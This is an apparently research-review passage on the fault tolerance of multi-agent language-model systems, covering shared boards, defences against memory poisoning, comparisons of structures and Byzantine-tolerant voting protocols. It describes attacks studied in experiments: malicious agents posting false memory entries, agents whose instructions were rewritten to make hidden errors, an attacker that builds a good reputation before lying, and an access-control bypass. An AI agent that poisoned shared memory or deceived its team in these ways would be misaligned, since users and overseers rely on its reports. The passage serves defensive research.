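An append-only board lets agents add entries but not change or delete old ones. This protects the warning about lost files from a bad cleaner, which could at most mark it as outdated. If agents also sign their entries, the board can't alter them unnoticed. But nobody can remove a flood of useless text, so an append-only board needs posting limits even more than an ordinary board does.

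Write permissions restrict who can post what. The release team could let only the test agent write in the section for test results, so that no other agent can replace them. MemClaw has four levels of trust, from agents that can only read to agents that can write in other groups' memories. Permissions have to cover every route to the data, however. When Margalit and colleagues tested the running system, an agent without the required trust level could still open another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier, because the program that handled such requests checked only which customer the entry belonged to. After a repair, all 36 attempts of this kind failed.

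Provenance records help agents trace a claim to its source. In another test, Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry named the one it came from. MemClaw reconstructed every chain with the right authors. But the writers in this test were honest, and a malicious one could name a false source or none. *MAP-Graph* (2026) uses such records to score an entry by multiplying values along its ancestry, so one doubtful source lowers the score of everything that builds on it. The score isn't meant to show whether an entry is true.

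The origin of a claim is easily lost when agents rewrite what they read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a web page in its own words. Weeks later, the summary looks like the agent's own knowledge. The origin can also be lost when a trusted tool repeats outside text, or when several copies of one claim look like independent confirmation.

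Louck's method labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived, whatever its text claims. Anything based on an untrusted entry is also untrusted. An agent can't take an important action because of such an entry unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. In tests on eight models, when the origin had been obscured in one of these ways, harmful actions succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and with a filter that judged the text. They succeeded 47% of the time with a defence that traced where entries came from, and never with Louck's method, which still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

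Louck's method also kept a tamper-evident log of its decisions. Removing the log did not change the number of successful attacks, because the log only helps people investigate afterwards. A signed, append-only board probably wouldn't reduce successful attacks either if no agent checks the entries before acting on them.

The method depends on correct labels, and Louck excludes memory shared between agents and false entries that merely influence an answer. In the release team, the method could stop an agent from publishing an update based on an unconfirmed note, but it wouldn't stop the note from swaying the agents' votes.

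### Copies of the board

Keeping the board on several servers lets the team continue if one server crashes or is corrupted. The limit on bad servers is separate from the limit on bad agents. Malkhi and Reiter's *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998) shows, by the same kind of overlap argument as for votes, that storing data when f servers may give false answers takes 3f + 1 servers if the entries are signed and 4f + 1 if they aren't. Unsigned entries need more servers because true copies have to outnumber false ones, whereas a reader can recognise a single genuine signed copy. To withstand one bad server, the release team would need four servers with signed entries or five with unsigned ones. Signed entries also need version numbers, because a bad server could otherwise present an old entry as the latest.

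DepSpace, which Bessani and colleagues presented in 2008, applies Byzantine fault tolerance to a whole shared workspace. Its servers carry out the same operations in the same order and enforce rules about who may read, add or remove entries.

Some boards can work with less coordination. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein, in *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Environments*, studied data structures whose copies become identical once they have received the same updates, in any order. They showed that some of these structures keep this property with any number of Byzantine participants, even if they equivocate. Such a structure would suit a growing collection of findings but wouldn't settle a vote, because two agents might count the entries while their copies still differ.

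All these systems store a false entry as reliably as a true one, so the team still has to check what agents write.

### Checking entries more than once

Xiong and colleagues' defence, MAPLE-Guard, checks entries at four points: when an agent writes one, when an agent retrieves one, when an entry moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent tries to reuse it. It scores each entry by its origin, its wording and how well earlier tasks went when agents used it. The researchers tested it on teams of eight agents, three of them malicious.

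On one set of tasks with Gemma 4 31B, the teams succeeded 88.4% of the time with all four checks and 65.0% with a check only at retrieval. In another experiment, removing the check on entries that move into shared memory lowered success the most, from 73.6% to 60.0%. This fits how a blackboard works, because once one agent's mistake enters shared memory, the whole team can use it as evidence.

But MAPLE-Guard learned from the benchmark's answer key whether each task had gone well. Without that information, success with all four checks fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, hardly better than with the single check that had it. A release team has no answer key, so it may learn that an entry was false only after users have lost their files. By then, other agents may have used the entry to approve further updates.

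## Why do experiments disagree about which structure is most resilient?

Hierarchies were the most resilient structure in one large experiment and the least resilient in another. Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems and scored the systems' work from 0 to 100. Hierarchies lost 5.5 points on average, flat groups lost 10.5 and chains lost 23.7. Zhou and colleagues instead damaged messages between non-faulty agents. Flat workflows completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

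Most of the conflict comes from the designs. The two teams of researchers broke different things and used the same names for different structures.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One agent produces errors | A message arrives damaged, late or not at all |
| Hierarchy | A top-level agent judges or reviews the others' work | A supervisor relies on a single worker |
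| Flat structure | Agents revise one another's work | A chain with an extra direct route to the last agent |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B |
| Most resilient | Hierarchy | Flat structure |

### A faulty worker and an honest judge

Huang and colleagues made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made hard-to-notice mistakes or by altering its messages after it wrote them. By default, the alterations changed a fifth of the lines or sentences. The systems wrote Python functions, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

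In the main comparison, the faulty agent always did the basic work, such as writing code, and a different, honest agent produced the final result. MAD, one of the two hierarchies, has two debaters and a judge. If one debater is faulty, the judge still receives the other's answer to the same question. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to this. In the chains, the faulty programmer wrote the only version of the code, so the tester had nothing to compare it with.

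The results for individual systems fit this explanation, but they don't show that hierarchies are resilient in general. The table gives the share of 164 programming problems that each system solved on GPT-3.5 when the researchers altered the faulty agent's messages. Code with logic errors runs but does the wrong thing, while syntax errors break the rules of the programming language.

| System | Structure | No errors | Logic errors | Syntax errors |
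|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2% | 40.9% | 75.6% |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| MAD | Hierarchy | 62.2% | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 72.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% |

With logic errors, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, the same as the chain MetaGPT. MAD lost only 8.5, so it accounts for most of the hierarchies' advantage on this task. With syntax errors, the two chains lost 10.7 points on average, slightly less than the hierarchies' 12.2. One of the chains, Self-collaboration, lost almost nothing because it uses a compiler, a program that rejects code with invalid syntax. It lost 35.3 points with logic errors, which the compiler couldn't catch.

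The overall averages also favour hierarchies because of the mix of tasks. One chain and one flat group could only write code, and the published scores add up only if programming makes up two-fifths of the average for chains and flat groups but a quarter for hierarchies. Faulty agents lowered programming scores by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 to 9.9 on the other tasks. If faulty agents had hurt all three structures equally on any given task, this weighting would still have put hierarchies 2.4 points ahead. That is about half of their lead over flat groups, but only a small part of their lead over chains.

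The main ranking doesn't cover faulty supervisors, though Huang and colleagues tested some in smaller experiments. AgentVerse's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 28% to 20% when the agent that solved them was faulty. It fell to 14% when the critic, which gives the final answer, was also faulty, and to 12% when the solver and the planner were faulty. In Camel and MetaGPT, a faulty agent that gave instructions did slightly more damage than a faulty agent that wrote code.

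Another small experiment came closer to isolating the effect of structure. It compared a team of four agents under one leader with four agents that all exchanged answers. Under the first kind of fault, scores on the arithmetic problems fell from 36% to 30% for the team with a leader and from 28% to 20% for the other team. Under the second, they fell to 28% and 16% respectively. The team with a leader lost less, but there were only 50 problems, so the losses differed by one or two problems.

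### A hierarchy with only one worker

In the chain that Zhou and colleagues tested, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent. Their hierarchy replaces the planner, verifier and decision agent with one supervisor, which gives the task to the worker and receives its evidence. The supervisor has no second worker's evidence to compare with the first's. If the release team's supervisor had only one worker and lost its report, it would have no evidence about the update.

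The "flat" workflow is the same chain rather than a group of equals, but it has a second path that sends the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. In the main tests, the researchers damaged only the normal path. Five of the six fault conditions affected the handoff of the worker's evidence, and the flat workflow still had an undamaged copy of that evidence.

The advantage of the flat workflow depended almost entirely on that copy:

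| Fault | Gain in success from switching the chain to the flat workflow |
|---|---|
| Evidence lost at the handoff | 66.5 percentage points |
| Evidence corrupted at the handoff | 42.3 points |
| An earlier message lost or corrupted | Less than 1 point |

The gain was probably smaller for corrupted evidence because the decision agent had two conflicting versions and could choose the wrong one. When the evidence was missing, the agent had only the good copy.

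In a follow-up test, the flat workflow succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the normal path and in none of 18 when it affected both paths. A hierarchy could also have a second path if, for example, the worker saved its report where the supervisor could read it directly.

The timing of a fault also mattered. One comparison used DeepSeek as the model and covered only website administration tasks that the hierarchy completed without a fault. The hierarchy still succeeded 94.6% of the time when a request to the worker was lost, 62.5% when a lookup result was lost, and never when the final evidence was lost. In 82 of 110 chain and hierarchy runs that lost a lookup result, agents obtained a later table, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

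If the three faults had been equally common, the hierarchy would have succeeded on about 52% of these tasks and the flat workflow on about 86%. The flat workflow would still have done better, but by much less than the 16-fold difference in the overall figures. However, agents rarely had such a second chance on other kinds of task.

The scoring also makes the overall success rates of 3.2% and 3.3% look worse, because for some tasks a correct answer counted only if the expected evidence supported it. One run produced the right answer but counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were lost on the way to the verifier.

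### Failures without a warning

A second path helps much less against silent failures, which give no immediate sign. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. That share was 76.2% when messages had missing content, 26.3% when messages were corrupted, and zero when the evidence message at the handoff never arrived or missed its deadline.

Zhou and colleagues recorded silent failures in 17.6% of faulted runs with the chain and 16.6% with the flat workflow. The flat workflow had far fewer failures of other kinds, so silent ones made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% in the chain. Adding a direct path from the test agent to the final reviewer would probably give the release team fewer breakdowns but almost as many failures that nobody notices at first.

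A team can also reach a correct final answer while one of its agents still holds an error. In another test, the flat workflow completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The undamaged copy kept the final answer correct but did not correct that agent. If the team later reused the agent's notes, the error could return.

### Changing the structure or the model

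Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a better model could substitute for a better structure. They compared 1,408 faulted cases across all three models and all three workflows. Switching models turned 0.2–4.5% of failures into successes, while switching to the flat workflow did so for 19.3–27.0%. The two changes mostly fixed different failures.

This result makes sense for lost messages, because no model can use evidence that never reaches it, but the choice of model can matter when an agent is malicious. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions, the performance of chains fell by 17.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 37.1 points with GPT-4o. They attribute the larger drop to GPT-4o being better at following the harmful instructions. Flat groups and hierarchies each lost about as much with one model as with the other.

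*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in MAS-FIRE, a study by Jia and colleagues that planted faults in three architectures. Structures with feedback loops, which let agents return work for correction, neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. Stronger models were not consistently more robust.

### Extra work is not the same as wrong answers

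A third study, by Kim and colleagues, seems to support hierarchies. They report that errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents but only 4.4-fold under centralized coordination. They tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and task but planted no faults, so the figures cover ordinary mistakes, not sabotage or broken connections.

The figures are also estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues derive them from the tokens (pieces of text) in the records of each run and call the measure *trace-level error amplification*. They describe it in words in the main text but give no formula there. They give each architecture one value and use it for every task.

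They also define a *task-level* measure, which is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Their average success rates allow a comparison of the two:

| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer-to-peer group | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
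| Supervisor with links between workers | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralized hierarchy | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, slightly above what these averages imply. Independent agents could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on more than half the tasks. The peer-to-peer group completed slightly more tasks than the hierarchy, even though its trace-level factor was higher.

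It is hard to tell what the 17.2 means for independent agents, which exchange no messages. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among these agents, but elsewhere attribute the same number to mistakes that pass unchecked into the final output. In their statistical model, the trace-level factor had no significant direct effect on performance after controlling for the other measurements.

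The result for independent agents also depends on how the system combined their outputs. An aggregator joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. Seven independent release reviewers who decide by majority vote would be a different system, because the other six could outvote one wrong reviewer.

The task mattered more than the type of structure. The centralized hierarchy scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel, but 50.3% lower on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the previous one.

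### Agents that answer at random

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied another kind of fault. Their agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers over several rounds and finally take a majority vote. In each round, every agent has the same probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

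This score is the average accuracy over all error rates from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy without faults. A team whose accuracy never fell would score 1.

In tests on chess moves with 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. The number of links mattered much less in the teams the researchers later optimised. On difficult mathematics problems, ten agents scored 0.813 with 10 links and 0.806 with 30, while twenty agents scored about 0.85 with 20 to 60 links. Better prompts also helped, including ones that warned agents about misleading answers from their neighbours.

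Studies also label structures inconsistently. In a case study with equal numbers of agents and links, a "hierarchical" network was more resilient than a "centralized" one, but Kim and colleagues use "centralized" for a supervisor with workers, which is itself a hierarchy. For ten agents with ten links, the method in *ResMAS* produced a decentralized network in which every agent had the same number of links.

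Random answers are much easier to outvote than lies. Suppose three of the seven release reviewers reach the right verdict and the other four choose at random between "ship" and "hold". The majority is still right about 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to choose correctly. If the four deliberately vote for the wrong verdict, the majority is always wrong. A network that copes well with random failures may therefore offer little protection against an attack.

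### What an extra link does

These experiments suggest that extra links protect a team against lost information but also spread falsehoods further. To see how far this holds, suppose several agents independently examine the update and report to one decider. In one case, each report has a 10% chance of getting lost. In the other, every report arrives, but each has a 10% chance of being false.

| Reports | All reports lost | At least one false | More than half false |
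|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 1%, plus an 18% chance of a tie |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 2.8% |

A decider that reads three reports instead of one is more likely to read something false (27% instead of 10%), but less likely to find that most of what it reads is false (2.8% instead of 10%). Extra links therefore help a decider that compares reports, but can harm one that believes the most persuasive report.

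The calculation assumes that the reports have separate sources. If one worker sends the same report along three paths, the copies protect against loss in transit, but if the report is false, so are all three copies. The flat workflow in the tests of message faults had two paths from one worker, so it would not have protected against a malicious worker. In MAD, the judge hears two debaters and so has two sources, which is why MAD could withstand a faulty debater.

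Other experiments mostly support the claim about lost information. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) traced pieces of information as agents passed them on. With GPT-4.1 mini, teams with direct links kept about 96–100% of the pieces, branching trees kept 78%, and networks where several branches merged kept 50%. An agent that merges several reports has to summarise them, so details can disappear even if every message arrives.

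The evidence on falsehoods is more mixed. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a team of agents had answered correctly and made one of the agents give a wrong answer. The researchers started with a fully linked team and removed links until only a chain remained. The fully linked team switched to a wrong final answer most often, and the chain reduced this effect by up to 19%.

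This contradicts the ranking by Huang and colleagues, in which chains did worst. The results probably differ because agents in a question-answering chain can often work out the answer themselves and ignore a wrong one, whereas the tester in a software chain such as MetaGPT depends on the programmer's code. Removing a link between agents can therefore stop false information from spreading in a question-answering chain, but can leave agents in a software chain with no alternative to it.

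Very sparse networks can also lose useful information. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors but still passed on useful information.

The most resilient structure can depend on the task, even when the attack stays the same. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that in the NetSafe experiments with one attacker, chains were more resilient on questions about facts and common sense, but fully linked groups were more resilient on mathematics. This may be because agents can check one another's calculations, so extra links spread corrections as well as errors. An agent that doesn't know a fact has less basis for rejecting a false answer.

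Structure may hardly matter if each agent can solve the whole problem alone. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven agents on school mathematics problems. It reports that most structures maintained consensus with as many as six malicious agents, and that tolerance stayed high even when malicious agents held critical positions. But six malicious agents leave only one honest agent, so agreement among the honest agents is automatic. The useful finding is that honest agents could keep a correct answer when nearly all the other agents were malicious.

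The number of adversarial agents can also matter more than how the agents are linked. In *Colosseum* (2026), several adversarial agents repeated the false claim that one agent was unavailable for meetings all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries across most of the networks, including chains, stars and fully linked groups. The quality of the final schedule changed less, so how much a lie spreads is an unreliable guide to how much damage it does.

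To predict how one bad agent will affect the release team, it helps to know how many separate sources report to the decider, whether the fault affects all of them, and whether the decider can check their reports. The description "hierarchy" is too vague for that.

### No direct comparison with a blackboard

No one appears to have tested a blackboard against the other three structures under the same faults. Nakamura and colleagues attacked teams that used blackboards in their test environment, Terrarium, but did not compare architectures. Huang and colleagues used only systems with direct messages, and the tests of message faults covered only the chain, the hierarchy and the flat workflow.

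Some researchers deliberately exclude blackboards. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compares structures while keeping the model, prompts and tasks the same. It excludes shared workspaces because agents that can all read the same state are equally well connected, whatever their other links. Kim and colleagues argue that classical blackboards need structured messages and don't suit language models well. Their argument is not a convincing reason to exclude all blackboards, because LbMAS already lets language-model agents communicate through one in ordinary language.

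A blackboard would probably do well in some tests of message faults and badly in others. If the worker posted its evidence on the board and the decision agent read it there, losing the verifier's message would do little harm, as in the flat workflow. But if the fault damaged the entry, every agent that read it would get the damaged version. A fair comparison would need to test both cases and a malicious agent that posts a false entry, and give the agents in every structure the same access to the original evidence.

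## Can Byzantine-tolerant protocols work for language-model agents?

Language-model agents can run a classical Byzantine-tolerant protocol unchanged. Each agent writes a verdict, signs it and sends it out, and the protocol gives every honest agent the same list of verdicts. The theorems don't depend on how an agent reached its verdict. Problems start when the group turns the list into a decision. Two agents can put the same verdict in different words, an agent can reach a different verdict each time it runs, and several honest agents can make the same mistake at once. The classical protocols also guarantee only that honest agents agree on an answer, but a release team needs that answer to be correct.

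### When are two answers the same vote?

Byzantine-tolerant protocols such as PBFT count matching messages, which works because non-faulty replicas of a service return identical results. Language-model agents seldom return identical text, even when they agree. One reviewer might write "Hold, the update deletes saved files" and another "Not ready, user data disappears during installation". Both mean "hold", but a program that compares the texts finds no match.

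The simplest remedy is a field that accepts only "ship" or "hold", but this can hide important differences in the agents' reasons. If one agent votes to hold because of lost files and another because of a missing licence notice, their votes match, and the team might fix only the notice and think it has resolved both objections.

A language model could instead judge which answers mean the same thing. This *semantic voting* keeps the detail but weakens the proof behind quorums, which assumes that all honest agents agree on which votes match. If each agent makes its own comparison, one may count five matching votes and another four. A single comparison program would give everyone the same count, but the team would have to trust that program. Similarity is also a poor basis for grouping votes, because "wait a day" may be close enough to "wait three days", and "wait three days" to "wait a week",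 although a day and a week are clearly different.

Agents can avoid the problem by voting yes or no on one exact text, but they may then approve a mediocre proposal when another agent had a better one.

Variation between runs can make an honest agent equivocate by accident. Suppose a reviewer sends its verdict to three other agents, loses its connection, and generates the message again for the remaining three. If the second run produces a different verdict, the two groups hold conflicting verdicts from the same reviewer. An agent should therefore generate its verdict once, sign it, and send everyone the same copy.

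### Seven votes or two?

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose each of the seven reviewers is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, four or more are wrong together only 0.3% of the time. But a common cause, such as a misleading comment in the code, may make all seven wrong at once.

| Share of each agent's errors with a common cause | Chance that the majority is wrong |
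|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

For comparison, if the errors are independent but one of the seven reviewers is a traitor who always votes for the wrong verdict, the majority is wrong 1.6% of the time. A common cause behind a fifth of the errors therefore does more damage than a traitor. Adding reviewers would hardly help in the common-cause case, because even with a thousand of them the majority would still be wrong 2% of the time.

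*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crash faults, so that a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents is enough to tolerate f errors. But a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed one, casts a wrong vote. The majority can still outvote f wrong answers if an honest program counts the votes and the correct answers match. If the agents share a weakness, however, more than f of them may be wrong.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they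 came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In a vote between "ship" and "hold", two wrong agents always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong at the same time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

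k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found φ = 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes and seven of them about 2.1. No number of such judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and no limit f below nine would have covered those cases.

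People often disagree about such sentences, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it contradicted the majority of 100 people. But the result was almost the same on a task with clearer answers, where the panel was worth 2.0 votes. The best judges from each of the seven families were together worth only 1.9 votes. The two judges with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Methods that gave some judges more weight than others closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, with one exception. That method was unstable: it closed more of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain vote on another.

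A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why mixing model families achieves so little. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. Using one method of reading verdicts from models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between families. Those correlations would raise the shared error rate to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Mixing families therefore removes about a fifth of the shared errors in this example, and a less accurate partner could easily cancel that gain. In their actual data, mixing families had inconsistent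 effects. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), while a calculation based on pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. A few of the 17 could be errors in the answer key. Still, any method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, can be right on at most 94.8% of these problems.

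A release team has no answer key, but it can detect some shared errors by asking each agent about two opposite claims, such as "the update deletes user files" and "the update deletes no user files". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one. When Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to pairs of models, it detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both had accepted in their written answers. It can't detect the rest because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

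### Six "Byzantine" agents out of seven

CP-WBFT, a protocol that Zheng and colleagues propose in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, gives more weight to confident agents. It has three steps:

1. Every agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is right.
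2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

One agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore outweighs six with 0.90. In the main tests, the researchers labelled six of seven agents Byzantine. With the classifier, the group answered all ten mathematics and all ten safety questions correctly in every network, including a star with a Byzantine agent at the centre. With stated confidence, it scored 90–100% on mathematics but only 20–40% on safety.

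Six out of seven is far more than a third, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the "Byzantine" agents were ordinary weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with one GPT-4o-mini. They followed the protocol and didn't lie about their confidence. In the mathematics tests with stated confidence, 59–70% of all first answers were correct, so the six weaker agents must have been right at least half the time.

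In the tests with the classifier, the weaker model got every question wrong because Zheng and colleagues had chosen questions that only the stronger model could answer. But they had also trained the classifier on answers marked right or wrong, and it judged new mathematics answers correctly about 85% of the time. The classifier therefore gave the group outside information about which agent to believe.

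The questions also had answers that an agent could work out alone, whereas an honest general in the Byzantine generals problem can't tell which of two conflicting messages is true. An agent that can check an answer itself can resist any number of lying agents without a protocol.

Ten questions are too few to establish much, since a method that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. In the chain with the classifier, the group's answer was always right even though its members didn't agree, and on average only three of the seven agents ended up with that answer. The third step seems to need a component that can see every agent's score, and the group would have to trust it.

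### Scores instead of a leader

Some designs record the agents' votes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none can secretly change an entry. In BlockAgents, a leader proposes a set of assessments, and the other agents debate it and accept it by majority vote. Trusted MultiLLMN changes its leader every round and gives agents with a good reputation more voting weight. Recording who voted for what doesn't show whether the votes were right. An attacker could also earn a good reputation before it starts to lie, much as the malicious agent did in Ahn and Chang's memory experiment.

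Jo and Park see two other weaknesses in these designs. Several bad leaders in a row can waste many rounds, and a group may accept its leader's answer when a better one is available. Their alternative, DecentLLMs, which they describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, has no leader:

1. *Worker* agents answer the question separately. They send their answers through a broadcast protocol that stops a worker from giving different answers to different recipients.
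2. *Evaluator* agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and each evaluator sends it to the user.

The geometric median limits the effect of extreme scores. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave an answer total scores between 66 and 100, and a malicious ninth gave it zero. The average of all nine scores was 79, but the geometric median was 88, close to the average of the honest scores.

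In another test on the same example, the system withstood up to six malicious evaluators alongside eight honest ones, but failed with seven malicious ones. Six out of fourteen is again more than a third, but this fits the classical theory because an honest majority is enough when agents sign their messages and the network has a known maximum delay, as they do here. DecentLLMs needs an honest majority among the workers and another among the evaluators. If the release team had three workers and four evaluators, it could withstand one traitor in each group, but not two in the same group.

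Jo and Park report that DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. They estimated the two voting scores instead of running the votes, and their assumption that the leader would propose an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking favours their own system. Some evaluators, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, were much stronger models than the workers and could probably have answered many of the questions directly. The malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, so their answers were easy to recognise.

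Even honest evaluators were unreliable. In the example with nine evaluators, a wrong answer scored 83 and a correct one 56. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* credits Jo and Park with proving that language-model agents need new verification methods, but their paper contains a design and experiments and no such proof.

### Each receiver does its own scoring

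In *Self-Anchored Consensus*, the protocol that Lee and colleagues propose, an agent ignores whatever confidence its neighbours claim and scores their answers itself. If each agent expects at most F bad neighbours, the protocol works as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It solves the problem again, compares the result with each neighbour's answer and scores that answer.
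4. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
5. It writes a new answer based on its old one and the answers it kept. Its instructions are to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Each agent makes one call to its language model at the start and two per round, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds and 91 for the six rounds in the experiments, while a simple vote needs seven. Extra links between agents make the prompts longer but don't add calls, because each agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one call.

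The idea of discarding suspicious messages predates language models. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies agents that each start with a number, such as a temperature reading, and have to converge on a common value. In every round, an agent ignores up to F of its neighbours' values above its own and up to F below it, then averages the rest with its own value. The honest agents should end up with the same number, which should lie within the range of their starting values. An agent doesn't need to know anything about the network beyond its own neighbours.

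### Which networks can afford to discard messages?

Discarding messages can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. One group starts with the value 2 and the other with 8. If F = 1, every agent ignores the only value it receives from the other group, so the two groups never converge, even though all eight agents are honest. The network satisfies Dolev's condition for withstanding one traitor. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses this kind of example to show that high connectivity isn't enough for such methods.

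LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. This guarantees that at least one of the groups still receives outside information after its members discard some messages.

A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, so each of its members has at least four neighbours outside it. The graph isn't 5-robust, because if the groups have three and four members, no agent has more than four neighbours outside its group.

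A star is only 1-robust, because if each group is a single worker, each worker's only neighbour is the supervisor. A chain is also only 1-robust, because the two groups can be the agents at either end, which have one neighbour each. A ring has more links but is still only 1-robust, because if the groups are two separate pairs of adjacent agents, each agent has only one neighbour outside its pair.

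For agents that average numbers, *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states that a (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees consensus despite F Byzantine agents. A complete graph of seven agents meets this condition for F = 1. Lee and colleagues require only (F + 1)-robustness, which the same graph meets for F = 3. Stars and chains meet either condition only for F = 0.

The larger number, F = 3, comes with a weaker guarantee. Lee and colleagues prove that each agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and that it rates every answer it keeps at least as high as its lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent. They also prove that discarding messages doesn't split the network into isolated parts. They don't prove that the agents agree or that their answers are right, so F = 3 is not comparable with the two traitors that seven agents can withstand under the classical theorem.

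Some tasks don't need every agent to agree. In the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2024, only enough agents to complete the task have to coordinate. This could suit reviewers who run a joint test, but the whole team still has to agree on whether to ship or hold the update.

### A direct comparison

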